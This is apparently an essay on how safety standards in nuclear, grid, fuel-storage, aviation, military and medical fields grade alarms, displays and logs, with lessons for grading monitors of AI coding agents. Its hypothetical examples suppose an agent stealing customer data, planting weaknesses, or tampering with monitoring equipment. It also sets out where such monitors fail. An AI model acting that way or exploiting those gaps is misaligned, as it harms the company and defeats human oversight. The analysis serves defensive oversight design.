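Most of the control system was still collecting accurate data and sending it to neighbouring organisations. If the operators had known about the alarm failure, they could have checked the readings by hand, although the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force notes that this would have meant continuously scanning many screens. An alarm system can be designed to report its own failure, but FirstEnergy's was not. The backup server offered little protection because it took over the same software and failed 13 minutes later.

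A separate monitor at MISO, the regional coordinator, was not working for most of the same afternoon. MISO used one program to estimate the state of the grid every five minutes and a second program to check that estimate for dangerous weaknesses. At about 12:15 the estimate went wrong because the first program had outdated information about one line. An analyst switched off the automatic runs to find the problem, fixed it, forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. Colleagues discovered this at about 14:40, but the program then failed because it had the wrong status for a second line. It was not fully working again until 16:04, two minutes before the blackout spread. MISO considered both programs to be still under development at the time.

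NERC, which set the grid's operating rules, attributes the 2003 blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). It rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. That is reasonable, since running a control room without any notice of alarm failure is itself a decision. But a technical rule can remove that choice by requiring companies to have such notice.

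Two such rules took effect in April 2018, almost 15 years later, and were still in force in 2025. The North American reliability standard TOP-010-1(i) requires grid operators to have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies control room staff when the alarm processor fails. According to the standard's guidance, this monitor must not fail together with the alarm processor. A companion standard, IRO-018-1(i), requires the same of regional coordinators such as MISO. Neither standard sets an assurance level for the alarm software itself, so a company can comply with ordinary software as long as staff are notified when it fails.

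### Buncefield, 2005

Buncefield is a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, north of London. Petrol began flowing into its Tank 912 at 18:50 on 10 December 2005, according to *Buncefield*, the Competent Authority's report of a joint investigation by two British regulators. At 03:05 the next morning the tank's gauge stuck, and the display showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. Three alarms, set at successively higher levels, all took their readings from this gauge, so none could sound.

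An independent switch near the top of the tank should then have closed the pipeline and sounded a final alarm, but it did not work. By 05:37 petrol was overflowing. Tanker drivers and passers-by noticed a white cloud of vapour and alerted the staff, who pressed the fire alarm at 06:01. The cloud exploded almost immediately, injuring more than 40 people but killing nobody. The fire burned for five days.

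For two and a half hours before the overflow, the supervisors had no alarm to warn them. They normally relied on the alarms to know when to stop filling a tank. One screen showed the gauges for all the depot's tanks, and that night the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. The supervisors also seem to have been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in one pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. The screen displayed an emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it to the valves, and several supervisors did not know this.

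Both safeguards had a history of trouble. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top of the tank and letting it settle. They did not enter these faults in the electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. The contractor that maintained it never found out why.

The depot had installed the switch in July 2004, 17 months before the explosion. The switch had a test lever, which a padlock was supposed to hold in its working position. The manufacturer did not explain this to the installers, who seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. Without the padlock, the lever could stay in or fall into a position that disabled the switch after a test. The formula for average unavailability does not allow for this, because it assumes that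 each test leaves the equipment working.

A company manual required the depot to list its safety-critical parts, and according to the depot's safety report, someone had critically reviewed the list. The Competent Authority found that staff had compiled the list without any real rationale and that it was too inaccurate to guide maintenance. In 2004, staff kept using Tank 912 for about 12 weeks after they knew its previous switch was not working, and Tank 911 operated without a switch for at least nine months. Even SIL 1, the least demanding level, allows only 10% downtime, so nine months without a switch would use up the allowance for seven and a half years.

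Courts later convicted five companies, which according to HSE's *Buncefield response* had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

### How the rules for fuel depots changed

Before the Buncefield explosion, guidance for fuel depots recognised the benefits of a separate detector for high fuel levels but mostly did not require it to stop the flow automatically. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) called for automatic protection that is physically and electrically separate from the gauge. The Board argued that a gauge and an alarm are not truly independent if both need the same person to respond, because an operator distracted by another event may miss both the rising level and the final alarm.

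The Board also wanted depots to choose a SIL for this protection by an agreed method, using realistic assumptions about how reliable their gauges are. The backup is needed far more often if the gauge sticks once a week than if it sticks once in ten years, so an assessor who assumed a reliable gauge at Buncefield would have set too low a SIL for the switch.

The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board separately recommended that depots keep records of all fuel movements and of the operation of the overfill protection for at least a year. Depots should store the records both on site and elsewhere, in a form that outsiders can read without specialist help. The Board wanted the records used for periodic review of whether the safeguards work and for investigation after an accident. Periodic review would have been useful at Buncefield well before the explosion, because 14 stuck readings in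 one log would have been hard to overlook.

Industry, trade unions and regulators turned these recommendations into a detailed standard, the Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). It requires overfill protection on large petrol tanks to meet at least SIL 1 and preferably to be automatic and separate from the gauge. A depot may use another arrangement if automatic shutdown would create more serious dangers elsewhere, but it must show that the result is equally safe. Under the standard, protection that includes a human operator is unlikely to be rated above SIL 1. Systems that don't meet SIL 1 still count as safety systems and should follow good practice.

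The minimum is modest for a standard that followed Britain's largest peacetime fire, though each depot must also carry out a risk assessment, which may show that it needs a higher level. The Process Safety Leadership Group put much of its effort into management duties that people at Buncefield had neglected, such as employing competent staff, testing regularly, controlling changes and recording every failure. These duties apply from SIL 1 upwards.

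### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2017–2020

The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If their readings differ too much, the message "AOA DISAGREE" should appear on the pilots' displays. Boeing intended this alert to be standard on every aircraft, but the display software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Most airlines had not bought the gauge, so the alert worked on only about a fifth of the fleet.

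Boeing's engineers discovered the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. The company considered the alert unnecessary for safe flight and left the correction for a software update planned for 2020. It did not inform the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, until after the first of two fatal crashes.

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Bali to Jakarta with a newly fitted sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The disagree message did not appear, so the crew reported only the other warnings they had received to the maintenance staff. The next morning the aircraft's flight-control software, acting on that sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that the missing message had deprived the maintenance staff of a clue to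 the faulty sensor. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In November 2020 the FAA allowed the 737 MAX to return to service on several conditions, including new display software with a working disagree message.

In the Lion Air case, a working alert would have helped mainly by giving the crew something to write down after the previous flight. It would not have stopped the flight-control software from pushing the nose down. Engineers can easily miss the alert's value as a record when they grade it only by what a pilot would do on seeing it.

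### Which failures a higher assurance level would have prevented

Investigators did not test what would have happened under stricter requirements, so the last column of this table is a judgement based on their findings.

| Failure | Main cause | Would a higher level probably have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Valve light at Three Mile Island | Specification: it showed the signal instead of the valve's position | Only if the review had covered what operators needed to know |
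| Alarm flood and late printer at Three Mile Island | Overload | Partly, as a test under accident conditions would have exposed the slow printer |
| FirstEnergy's alarm software | Software fault, with no notice of failure | Yes, at least the lack of notice |
| MISO's grid monitor | An analyst left it switched off | Perhaps, through a check before returning it to service |
| Tank gauge at Buncefield | Maintenance | Only if managers had acted on the fault records |
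| High-level switch at Buncefield | Hazardous design and poor instructions | Yes, if every company involved had done the work |
| Emergency stop button at Buncefield | Nobody connected it | Yes, through a test of the complete function |
| Disagree alert on the 737 MAX | Software did not match Boeing's own intention | Yes, through a test on an aircraft without the optional gauge |

The 737 MAX is the clearest case for a higher assurance level. Engineers had the right requirement for the alert, and checking the software against it would have revealed the mistake. A higher level would also have helped after the discovery, because Boeing postponed the correction on the grounds that the alert was not important for safety. An assurance level affects how quickly a company fixes a known fault as well as how carefully it builds the equipment.

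FirstEnergy's case is nearly as strong, but it supports a narrower measure, a simple separate program that reports when the alarm software stalls. Very careful development might have removed the fault that caused the stall, but a separate program could have reported it whatever the cause. Someone would probably have learned of the failure at about 14:15, before any of FirstEnergy's major lines had touched a tree, instead of at 15:41.

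The light at Three Mile Island is harder to judge. Better wiring or a more reliable bulb would have made no difference, because the light correctly showed the signal it was connected to. A strict assurance process also includes a review of the specification. The light was added because the valve had stuck before, so a reviewer might have asked what it would show if the valve stuck again. That question would have exposed the flaw, but checking only that the light matched its drawings would not have.

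Buncefield shows that a grade achieves little if nobody does the work it requires. The depot had a safety report, a list of critical parts and independent audits. According to the Competent Authority, the audits checked whether management systems existed, but not whether anyone used them or whether they worked. *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing to achieve the expected risk reduction*, by the process-safety consultant Foord, describes a power station that tested all its automatic shutdown devices every year. One device failed two tests in a row because nobody had repaired it after the first. Foord considers design mistakes and human factors more important causes of alarm and automatic shutdown failures than random hardware faults.

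Higher assurance levels help least with alarm overload. Foord cites an industry guideline that treats fewer than ten alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset as manageable for one operator. Even if all of the hundred or more alarms at Three Mile Island had met SIL 3 and worked perfectly, the operators would still have had too many to read. Foord also describes a gas platform with 6,000 alarms, of which 3,000 had top priority, so the priorities did not help operators decide which to answer first. Alarm priority differs from assurance level, but a company that grades every monitor as critical could have the same problem deciding which to test and repair first.

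Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* reports that the commission on Three Mile Island blamed mainly people rather than equipment. The two are hard to separate, because the operators relied partly on what the control panel showed them when they made their mistakes. But their training had not prepared them to recognise the reactor's condition, so a correct valve light would have addressed only one source of their confusion.

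### The monitors that never led to an accident

Because an inquiry starts with an accident, it cannot show how often similar equipment works. Thousands of gauges, alarm programs and logs without any formal grade may have worked well for decades. Four accidents therefore can't provide a failure rate or show that low-grade monitors in general are unsafe.

The same selection can also hide failures. If a tank never overfills, its disabled switch causes no accident and nobody opens an inquiry. After Buncefield, investigators identified a potential problem with the setting of the same manufacturer's switches at other sites, where there had been no explosion. In July 2006 the regulator warned the companies that relied on these switches. Silent failures of AI monitors can escape investigation in the same way.

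The inquiries also don't show whether stricter requirements are worth their cost. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board made no detailed cost-benefit assessment where it considered the need for action self-evident or where the industry had already made commitments. That may be reasonable for tanks holding millions of litres of petrol, but it is a weak basis for grading a monitor whose failure would do far less damage. British regulators visited 108 fuel depots after the explosion. A count of stuck gauges and disabled switches at the depots that had never overflowed would help more in choosing the right assurance level than another accident inquiry would.

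## How established safety standards grade alarms, displays and records

Regulators have rarely had counts like that, yet they still had to decide how good an alarm, display or record must be. Nuclear, chemical, military and medical regulators set different rules, but nearly all the rules start from what a person is supposed to do with the information.

### Nuclear instruments

After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rewrote its guidance on the instruments operators need during an accident. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.97* (1983) sorts what those instruments measure into five types.

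- Type A variables tell operators when to take a planned manual action that a safety system depends on and that no automatic control performs.
- Type B variables show whether the plant is achieving its safety functions, such as cooling the core.
- Type C variables show whether a barrier that holds in radioactive material has broken or may soon break.
- Type D variables show whether individual safety systems are running.
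- Type E variables show how much radioactive material is escaping.

A variable's type largely determines which of three design categories applies. Category 1, the strictest, covers all Type A variables and the key variables of Types B and C. A key variable is the one that most directly shows whether the function is working. Category 1 instruments need standby power on site, a continuous live display, and enough redundancy that no single failure leaves operators without the information. If two redundant displays disagree in a way that could lead operators to skip a safety action, the NRC says the plant should add another channel, or an instrument that measures a different variable with a known relationship to the first.

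Category 2 generally covers the key variables of Types D and E. It drops the requirements for redundancy, earthquake resistance and continuous display. Category 3 covers backup and diagnostic readings, for which good commercial equipment is enough.

Two readings on the same subject can therefore get very different grades. In a boiling water reactor, neutron flux is in Category 1 because it shows directly whether the chain reaction has stopped. The position of the control rods, which stop the reaction, is only in Category 3 because it is used to verify the flux reading. For the coding agent, a count of data leaving the company's network is like neutron flux, and a status light showing that the agent is "suspended" is like rod position.

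The grade of a record similarly depends on whether operators will read it during the accident. A plant must record at least one of the redundant channels for a Category 1 variable. If operators need to see a trend immediately to act, the recording has to be continuously available on dedicated, redundant recorders. Otherwise, the plant may keep the data in computer memory and call it up on demand.

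Instruments in all three categories, even backups, need a programme of testing and calibration, controlled access to their settings, and a design that avoids confusing readings. As far as practicable, they should also measure the variable directly, which the valve light at Three Mile Island did not do.

In 2002 a working group of the engineering association IEEE replaced the list of variables with criteria for choosing them. According to the introduction to a later edition of its standard, reproduced by GlobalSpec, the group also wanted one set of requirements for each type of variable instead of up to three categories. NRC (2019) endorsed the 2016 edition with some exceptions.

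### Why the summary screen could be ordinary equipment

The NRC also required plants to install a safety parameter display system, a computer screen that gathers the most important readings so that operators can judge the state of the plant at a glance. In a 1982 supplement to its post-accident requirements, the NRC placed the display below the highest grade, deciding that it need not survive a single failure or an earthquake, or meet the electrical standards for safety equipment.

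The decision rested on the fact that operators would still have the high-grade instruments on the control panel if the screen failed. The NRC also required procedures and training for working both with and without the screen. Under the 1983 guide, a simple meter needs qualification from sensor to dial. If the signal goes to a computer display, the requirement stops at an isolation device, which keeps electrical faults in the computer from reaching the safety instruments.

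The display still had to pass a review by the NRC, which examined how the plant had verified the hardware and software, whether the sensors were accurate, how reliable the display was, and how the designers had isolated it from the safety systems.

An AI company could use the same argument for a dashboard that summarises what hundreds of agents are doing. The dashboard could be ordinary software if the engineer on duty also had a few simple, well-tested readings, such as the volume of data leaving the network, and had practised working from those alone. If the dashboard is the engineer's only view of the agents, it needs the same grade as the panel instruments in a reactor.

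### Correcting the label

Under American nuclear licensing rules, equipment labelled "safety-related" must meet stricter requirements, known as special treatment. The relief valve at Three Mile Island did not have this label, while plenty of equipment that hardly affects accident risk does.

NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) created a voluntary rule, 10 CFR 50.69, to correct both errors. The current text, in eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, keeps the old label and adds a second test. A function is safety-significant if losing or degrading it could seriously reduce the safety margin, raise the risk, or weaken defence in depth (the use of several layers of protection). Combining the label with this test gives four risk-informed safety classes (RISC).

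| | Function is safety-significant | Function has low significance |
|---|---|---|
| Has the "safety-related" label | RISC-1: keeps its special treatment, and the plant checks that this supports the performance assumed in the risk analysis | RISC-3: loses much of its special treatment, but still needs inspection, testing and timely repair |
| Lacks the label | RISC-2: the plant makes the same check, monitors performance, and reports any event that disables a significant function | RISC-4: needs little beyond ordinary industrial practice |

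RISC-2 is the class for under-graded equipment. A company might classify its payment system as critical and its monitoring dashboard as an "internal tool" because customers never see the dashboard. If the company relies on the dashboard to learn that an agent is stealing passwords, this is the kind of mislabelling RISC-2 was meant to fix. Under RISC-2, the plant has to make sure that the equipment's treatment matches what the risk analysis assumes about it, which may require much less than the full nuclear quality programme.

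The savings come from RISC-3 equipment, which no longer needs the NRC's quality-assurance programme or its special qualification for harsh environments. The owner must only have "reasonable confidence" that the equipment will still work in the conditions it was designed for.

Plants have an incentive to find equipment unimportant because the rule offers them savings for doing so, so the NRC added several safeguards. A plant must categorise whole systems, not just the components where relaxed requirements would save it the most. The categorisation draws on a peer-reviewed probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how failures could combine into an accident. A panel with expertise in risk analysis, operations and engineering makes the decision, and the plant must show that any increase in the risk of core damage is small. The plant must also document its reasons before dropping any requirement,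 and review the results against operating experience at least once every two refuelling outages.

AI companies could already copy the panel and the written reasons. The risk model is harder to copy because nobody has decades of failure data on coding agents. A company that used the four classes without such a model would be relying on its panel's judgement, which is still better than relying on the label.

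### The tenfold threshold for process alarms

At chemical works and fuel depots in Britain, the grade of an alarm depends on how much protection the company claims it provides. HSE, the safety regulator, does not class most alarm systems as safety-related. These systems help operators correct small problems before an automatic shutdown is needed. If a company claims that an alarm makes an accident more than ten times less likely, the alarm and the operator together become a safety-related system that must meet SIL 1 or SIL 2.

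HSE takes this rule from EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems published by an association of companies that use industrial equipment. The association's own definition is slightly broader, requiring SIL 1 "or higher". It also requires the average probability of failure for the whole function, including the operator's action, to be below 0.1.

The threshold is hard to reach when operator error is included. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to respond correctly one time in ten. If alarm design, instructions and training are given exceptional care and reviewed regularly, HSE may accept a rate of one in a hundred, but no lower. The table below combines operator failure rates in that range with illustrative figures for the equipment (the sensor, alarm and valve).

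| Operator fails | Equipment fails | Whole function fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10.9% | Misses SIL 1 |
| 5% | 4% | 8.8% | Meets SIL 1 |
| 1% | 8% | 8.9% | Meets SIL 1 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% | Meets SIL 1, narrowly misses SIL 2 |

A typical operator's errors use up all the failures SIL 1 allows, so the function misses SIL 1 however good the equipment is. With an outstanding operator, the function can meet SIL 1 even if the equipment fails on as many as 9% of demands. On HSE's figures, a function that depends on a person cannot reach SIL 2, although a company can still build the alarm equipment to that level. The engineer in the coding-agent example also overlooks or misjudges one alert in ten, so the company could not claim more than a tenfold reduction from alerts alone.

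Once an alarm passes the threshold, EEMUA 191 adds requirements that have little to do with hardware. The alarm must be independent of the ordinary control system, unless that system is also safety-related. It must look different from other alarms, have the highest priority, and stay in view while it is active. The operator's response must be written down, simple and always the same, and the operator must be trained in it. The company must also state and verify the workload it assumes. A dashboard that shows a password theft as one more row in a scrolling list would fail to meet several of these requirements.

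Some alarms below the threshold of a tenfold risk reduction also have extra requirements. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* gives four example classes of alarm. Alarms about equipment reliability or product quality are normally general alarms. An alarm that reduces the risk of a major accident by a factor of up to ten is a "highly managed alarm" and requires extra documentation, training, maintenance and testing. If the factor is above ten, the alarm is also part of a safety instrumented system and must follow the process industry's version of IEC 61508.

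HSE's advice on records is mostly about keeping events off the alarm screen. Anything that doesn't deserve the operator's attention should not be an alarm, and a log may suit events that concern only engineers. HSE adds that the plant may then need a system for assessing the logged events, so that maintenance staff act on them in time.

Because the grade depends on how much risk reduction a company claims for its alarm, the company can avoid SIL 1 by claiming less. The benefit is that it must then find the missing risk reduction elsewhere, perhaps in an automatic shutdown. But a company can lower the claim on paper while its staff go on relying on the alarm as heavily as the supervisors at Buncefield did.

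### Military software and the operator who must act

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, grades software by how bad the possible accident is and how much control the software has over it, on the premise that nobody can estimate a failure probability for most software. Displays have their own place on the scale of control.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
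|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controls hazardous equipment, with no chance for anyone or anything to step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | Controls such equipment but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards behind it | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
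| 4 | Informs an operator who need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The numbers under each severity are criticality indexes, and each index sets a minimum amount of work. At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. Index 2 does not require code analysis, and index 3 does not require design analysis either. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. Index 5 requires no safety work once safety engineers have confirmed that the software belongs at that level.

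A screen on which an operator must act immediately is in the same category as software that moves the equipment. If the display freezes, the accident happens, just as it would if the controlling software failed. A screen that only informs the operator is two categories lower. For a catastrophic hazard, that means index 3 instead of index 1, and nobody has to analyse the design or the code.

Software that carries safety-significant or time-sensitive data cannot be in the bottom category, even if it makes no decisions. A small program that forwards an agent's commands from the log to the monitor would therefore need a grade, although its developers might think of it as basic infrastructure.

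Unlike IEC 61508, the standard also counts financial loss in its severity scale, which makes it useful for AI oversight. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, and critical if it could cost between $1 million and $10 million. The standard was written for weapons and vehicles, but a company could use this scale to rate a theft of customer passwords without arguing about whether anyone was physically hurt.

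The standard ranks alarms low among the ways to deal with a hazard. Designers should first try to eliminate the hazard, then change the design to make it less likely or less severe, and then add engineered safeguards. Warning devices come fourth, ahead of only signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. So before a company grades the dashboard for an agent that has access to passwords, it should ask whether the agent needs that access.

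### Medical data and active monitoring

American medical rules moved in the opposite direction from the nuclear ones and loosened the regulation of records. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes, from class I, the least strictly regulated, to class III, the most. Software that only transferred or stored data from medical devices used to fall into class III by default. In 2011 the FDA moved these products to class I under the name "medical device data systems", and in 2015 it announced that it would not enforce even the class I requirements. Congress went further in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which removed software that only transfers, stores, converts or displays such data from the legal definition of a medical device.

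The FDA still regulates software for active patient monitoring, meaning monitoring where the patient's condition or setting calls for a timely response. A nurses' station that displays readings from bedside monitors in intensive care is therefore a regulated device, but an app that shows a relative someone's latest blood glucose reading, with no expectation of immediate clinical action, is not. The FDA also generally regulates software that interprets the data or generates alarms, because such software does more than pass data along.

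The FDA makes a similar distinction for the software that manufacturers use to make devices and run their quality systems. Its guidance *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software*, finalized in September 2025, classifies a software function as high-risk if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. Functions that only collect and record data for later review, with no direct effect on production, are generally not high-risk, so the manufacturer can test them informally and keep brief records. Software that automatically tracks trends in data essential to device safety is high-risk and needs more rigorous testing.

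The 2025 guidance is less strict about alerts than the other schemes. Software that adds alerts for departures from an established process generally counts as low-risk. This makes sense in a factory, where inspections and other controls can still catch a bad product after a missed alert. An engineer watching a coding agent overnight may have no such backup, so the intensive-care monitor is the better model for AI oversight.

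### One dashboard and one archive under all five schemes

Suppose a company's dashboard shows the monitor's warnings to the engineer on duty, who must suspend any coding agent that is stealing data. No automatic safeguard would stop the theft, and a large theft would cost the company $5 million. Every night the company copies all the agents' commands to an archive, which the security team reads days later. Neither the monitor nor the dashboard depends on the archive. None of the schemes applies to such a company, so the last two columns apply them by analogy.

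| Scheme | Deciding test | Alert dashboard | Archive log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory Guide 1.97 | What do operators need the reading for, and how directly does it show the function? | Category 1: redundant, continuous, with standby power | Category 3: good commercial equipment |
| 10 CFR 50.69 | Would losing the function significantly affect safety, whatever its label? | RISC-2: important despite having no label | RISC-4: ordinary practice |
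| EEMUA 191 and HSE | Does the company claim more than a tenfold risk reduction? | SIL 1 with the engineer counted in, or a highly managed alarm if the claim is tenfold or less | No SIL, but someone must review it |
| MIL-STD-882E | Must an operator act on it immediately, and how bad is the accident? | Index 2: analysis down to the design, and in-depth testing | Index 4 if it informs safety decisions, otherwise index 5 |
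| FDA rules | Does someone need to respond in time, or does the software only store and pass on data? | Regulated, like active patient monitoring | Outside device regulation, with light checks |

Every scheme grades the dashboard near the top and the archive near the bottom. The two may run on the same servers and be built by the same team, so a rule that graded by component type could easily have given them the same level.

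Small changes to the arrangement can alter the grades, even if the dashboard itself stays the same. If the company installs a network gate that blocks most thefts automatically, and adds other independent safeguards behind the dashboard, the military standard puts the dashboard in control category 3 and changes its index from 2 to 3, a less demanding level. Under the British rule, the company could claim less risk reduction for the alert because the gate would provide part of it.

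The archive's grade can rise just as easily. If a developer saves money by having the monitor read commands from the archive, the archive gets the dashboard's grade under all five schemes. This change is easy to miss because the archive's own code stays the same. The NRC, like IEC 61508, applies the strictest requirements of any use to a shared instrument.

The schemes are less suited to slow harm. If an agent has planted a weakness that only someone reading the archive could catch in time, the archive protects the company, but nobody has to act on it immediately. The archive fits none of the military standard's relevant control categories, because category 2 requires immediate action, category 3 assumes several independent safeguards, and category 4 assumes that no action is needed. The FDA's test of a timely response could also fail to cover it. The test in 10 CFR 50.69 works better because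 it depends on what the company would lose if the function failed, not on the speed of response.

None of the five tests covers an agent that tampers with the equipment, either. The closest provision in the 1983 nuclear guide is for administrative control over who can adjust instruments or take them out of service. An archive at Category 3 needs that control as much as a dashboard at Category 1 does, and for AI it should probably be the first requirement.

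### The case against grading everything high

If high assurance makes equipment more dependable, should every monitor and log be required to have it? The process industry has argued over a small version of this question. When an automatic shutdown signals a valve to close, a sensor on the valve can often report whether it did. The industry disagrees about whether to add an alarm for when the valve fails to close. Kemble, a safety consultant, reviews the arguments in *Final element failure alarms* (2022) without settling on an answer.

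Adding the alarm can be as simple as ticking a box in the control software, because many plants already have the signal it needs. The alarm could reveal a hidden failure and give operators a chance to stop the process some other way, and it would leave a record for later reviews of how reliable the valve is.

But an alarm that protects life counts as highly managed. The plant has to test it before use and periodically afterwards, document each test, and train operators before they take responsibility for it. If the alarm is out of service for more than one shift, the plant generally needs an interim arrangement. Adding such an alarm to every shutdown function could considerably increase the number of highly managed alarms, although good practice is to keep that number low. The extra parts may also make the shutdown function less reliable, which would cancel the benefit. Operators might also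 treat the absence of an alarm as proof that the valve had closed. These are reasons for caution, but Kemble offers no data on how often any of this happens.

Grading AI monitors would have the same drawbacks, and two of them could be worse. Companies change AI models and monitors far more often than chemical plants change their valves. If every change to a monitor needs new analysis and independent review, a known blind spot may remain for weeks before the fix is released. Repairs can also be delayed because they seem unimportant, as when Boeing put off repairing an alert. A high grade makes a fix more urgent, but it also slows the release.

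Buying a high-grade monitor can also leave too little money for other monitors. Suppose an agent could steal data by four equally likely routes, and the company can afford either one high-grade monitor on one route or an ordinary monitor on each. If the high-grade monitor misses 1% of attempts on its route, it catches about 25% of all attempts, because it doesn't cover the other three routes. If the ordinary monitors each miss 10%, they catch 90%. The fourfold price difference is hypothetical, but even a perfect monitor on one route would catch only 25%.

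Nuclear regulators have taken this objection seriously for decades and are now giving it more weight. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposal from July 2026, includes optional quality-assurance rules with explicit directions for matching requirements to an item's contribution to safety and risk. The NRC estimates net savings of $1.86 billion for itself and the industry, but this covers the whole package, which has 17 separate measures according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The estimate therefore doesn't isolate the cost of over-grading. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told the magazine that the agency hoped to send a final rule to the commissioners for review around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

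### How the schemes limit the cost

All five schemes treat grading everything high as a mistake and offer several ways to avoid it. The simplest is to keep the high-grade part small. For example, the isolation device between a nuclear instrument and the plant's summary screen lets the plant replace the screen without requalifying the instrument. An AI company could likewise build the alert channel and the stop control to a high level and change them rarely, while updating the learned detector every week. This would address most of the concern that high grading slows fixes, provided that a faulty detector update cannot disable the alert channel.

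A low grade can also allow the use of a helpful instrument that could not meet a higher one. The NRC places some equipment in Category 3 because it is only a backup, and some because the state of the art cannot support stricter requirements. The second reason applies to the learned detectors that watch AI agents, since nobody can yet show that they meet a high level. A company that refused to use them for that reason would have no detector. The nuclear approach would be to install the detector as good commercial equipment, test it regularly, and make sure that no safety claim depends on it alone.

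The British threshold limits cost by tying the assurance a monitor needs to the protection the company claims for it. A monitor claimed to reduce risk less than tenfold needs care and testing but no SIL, so a company can afford ordinary monitors on all four routes in the example. If together they are its main defence, the company is claiming substantial protection from the group. The parts they share, such as the alert channel, should then meet the higher grade, since one good alert channel costs less than four high-grade monitors.

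Grading fails if the people who assign the grades have a reason to set them low and nobody checks. The NRC guards against this by relying on an expert panel and on its own approval of the method. Under the Department of Defense's rules, developers who skip any of the tasks for software at index 1 must record the software's contribution to the system's risk as high. The program manager must then document a choice between paying for the missing work and preparing a formal request that someone with the authority accept the risk.

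## What experiments show about people who rely on alerts

When a monitor misses something, no alarm sounds, and the person relying on it has to notice the problem unaided. Companies often justify a low grade for a monitor by saying that this person can catch whatever it misses. British guidance on process alarms counts the operator as part of the safety function and assumes that one response in ten fails, but that figure applies to operators who have received an alarm.

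Psychologists study this as automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. People make an omission error when they overlook a problem because an automated aid did not report it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid despite evidence against it.

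### When the aid stays silent

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people with and without an automated aid in a simulated flight. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each completed eight trials of just over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. It failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

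Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% accuracy with the aid, or 35% missed, but the average of 2.44 fits the students' overall scores.) Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the instruments in front of them contradicted it.

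The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. That is a good reason to install a monitor, but it doesn't show that a person can be counted on as its backup. Students with the aid missed two in five of the events that the aid missed, compared with one in 33 for students who worked without it. A company that relied on the unaided rate would therefore overestimate how many of the monitor's misses a person would catch.

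The students estimated that the aid reported 81% of events, when it actually reported 94%, so excessive faith in the aid does not explain their omission errors. These errors were more common among students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the task.

In Skitka's next experiment, adding a second person, training or a prompt did not change the number of omission errors either, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with the co-pilot also solving multiplication problems. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions, some that they must, and some learned about both types of error. Half also saw "Verify" beside every instruction. Students who had learned about the errors did follow fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 instead of 3.84. A prompt that appears only beside an instruction is unlikely to help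 when the aid gives no instruction.

Personal accountability looks more promising. Stein's (2026) review for nuclear risk analysts, *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both types. Merely following a procedure did not give the same protection.

### Misses compared with false alarms

In a 2007 synthesis of earlier experiments, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon concluded that an aid does more harm than good when its reliability falls below about 0.7. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites that synthesis but puts the threshold at around 0.75. It adds that people may keep depending on an aid below the threshold even when they would do better to ignore it.

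The threshold is hard to apply to AI monitors, because reliability here means the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct. A detector that wrongly flags 10 of an agent's 10,000 nightly commands is right 99.9% of the time, yet on most nights every alert is false.

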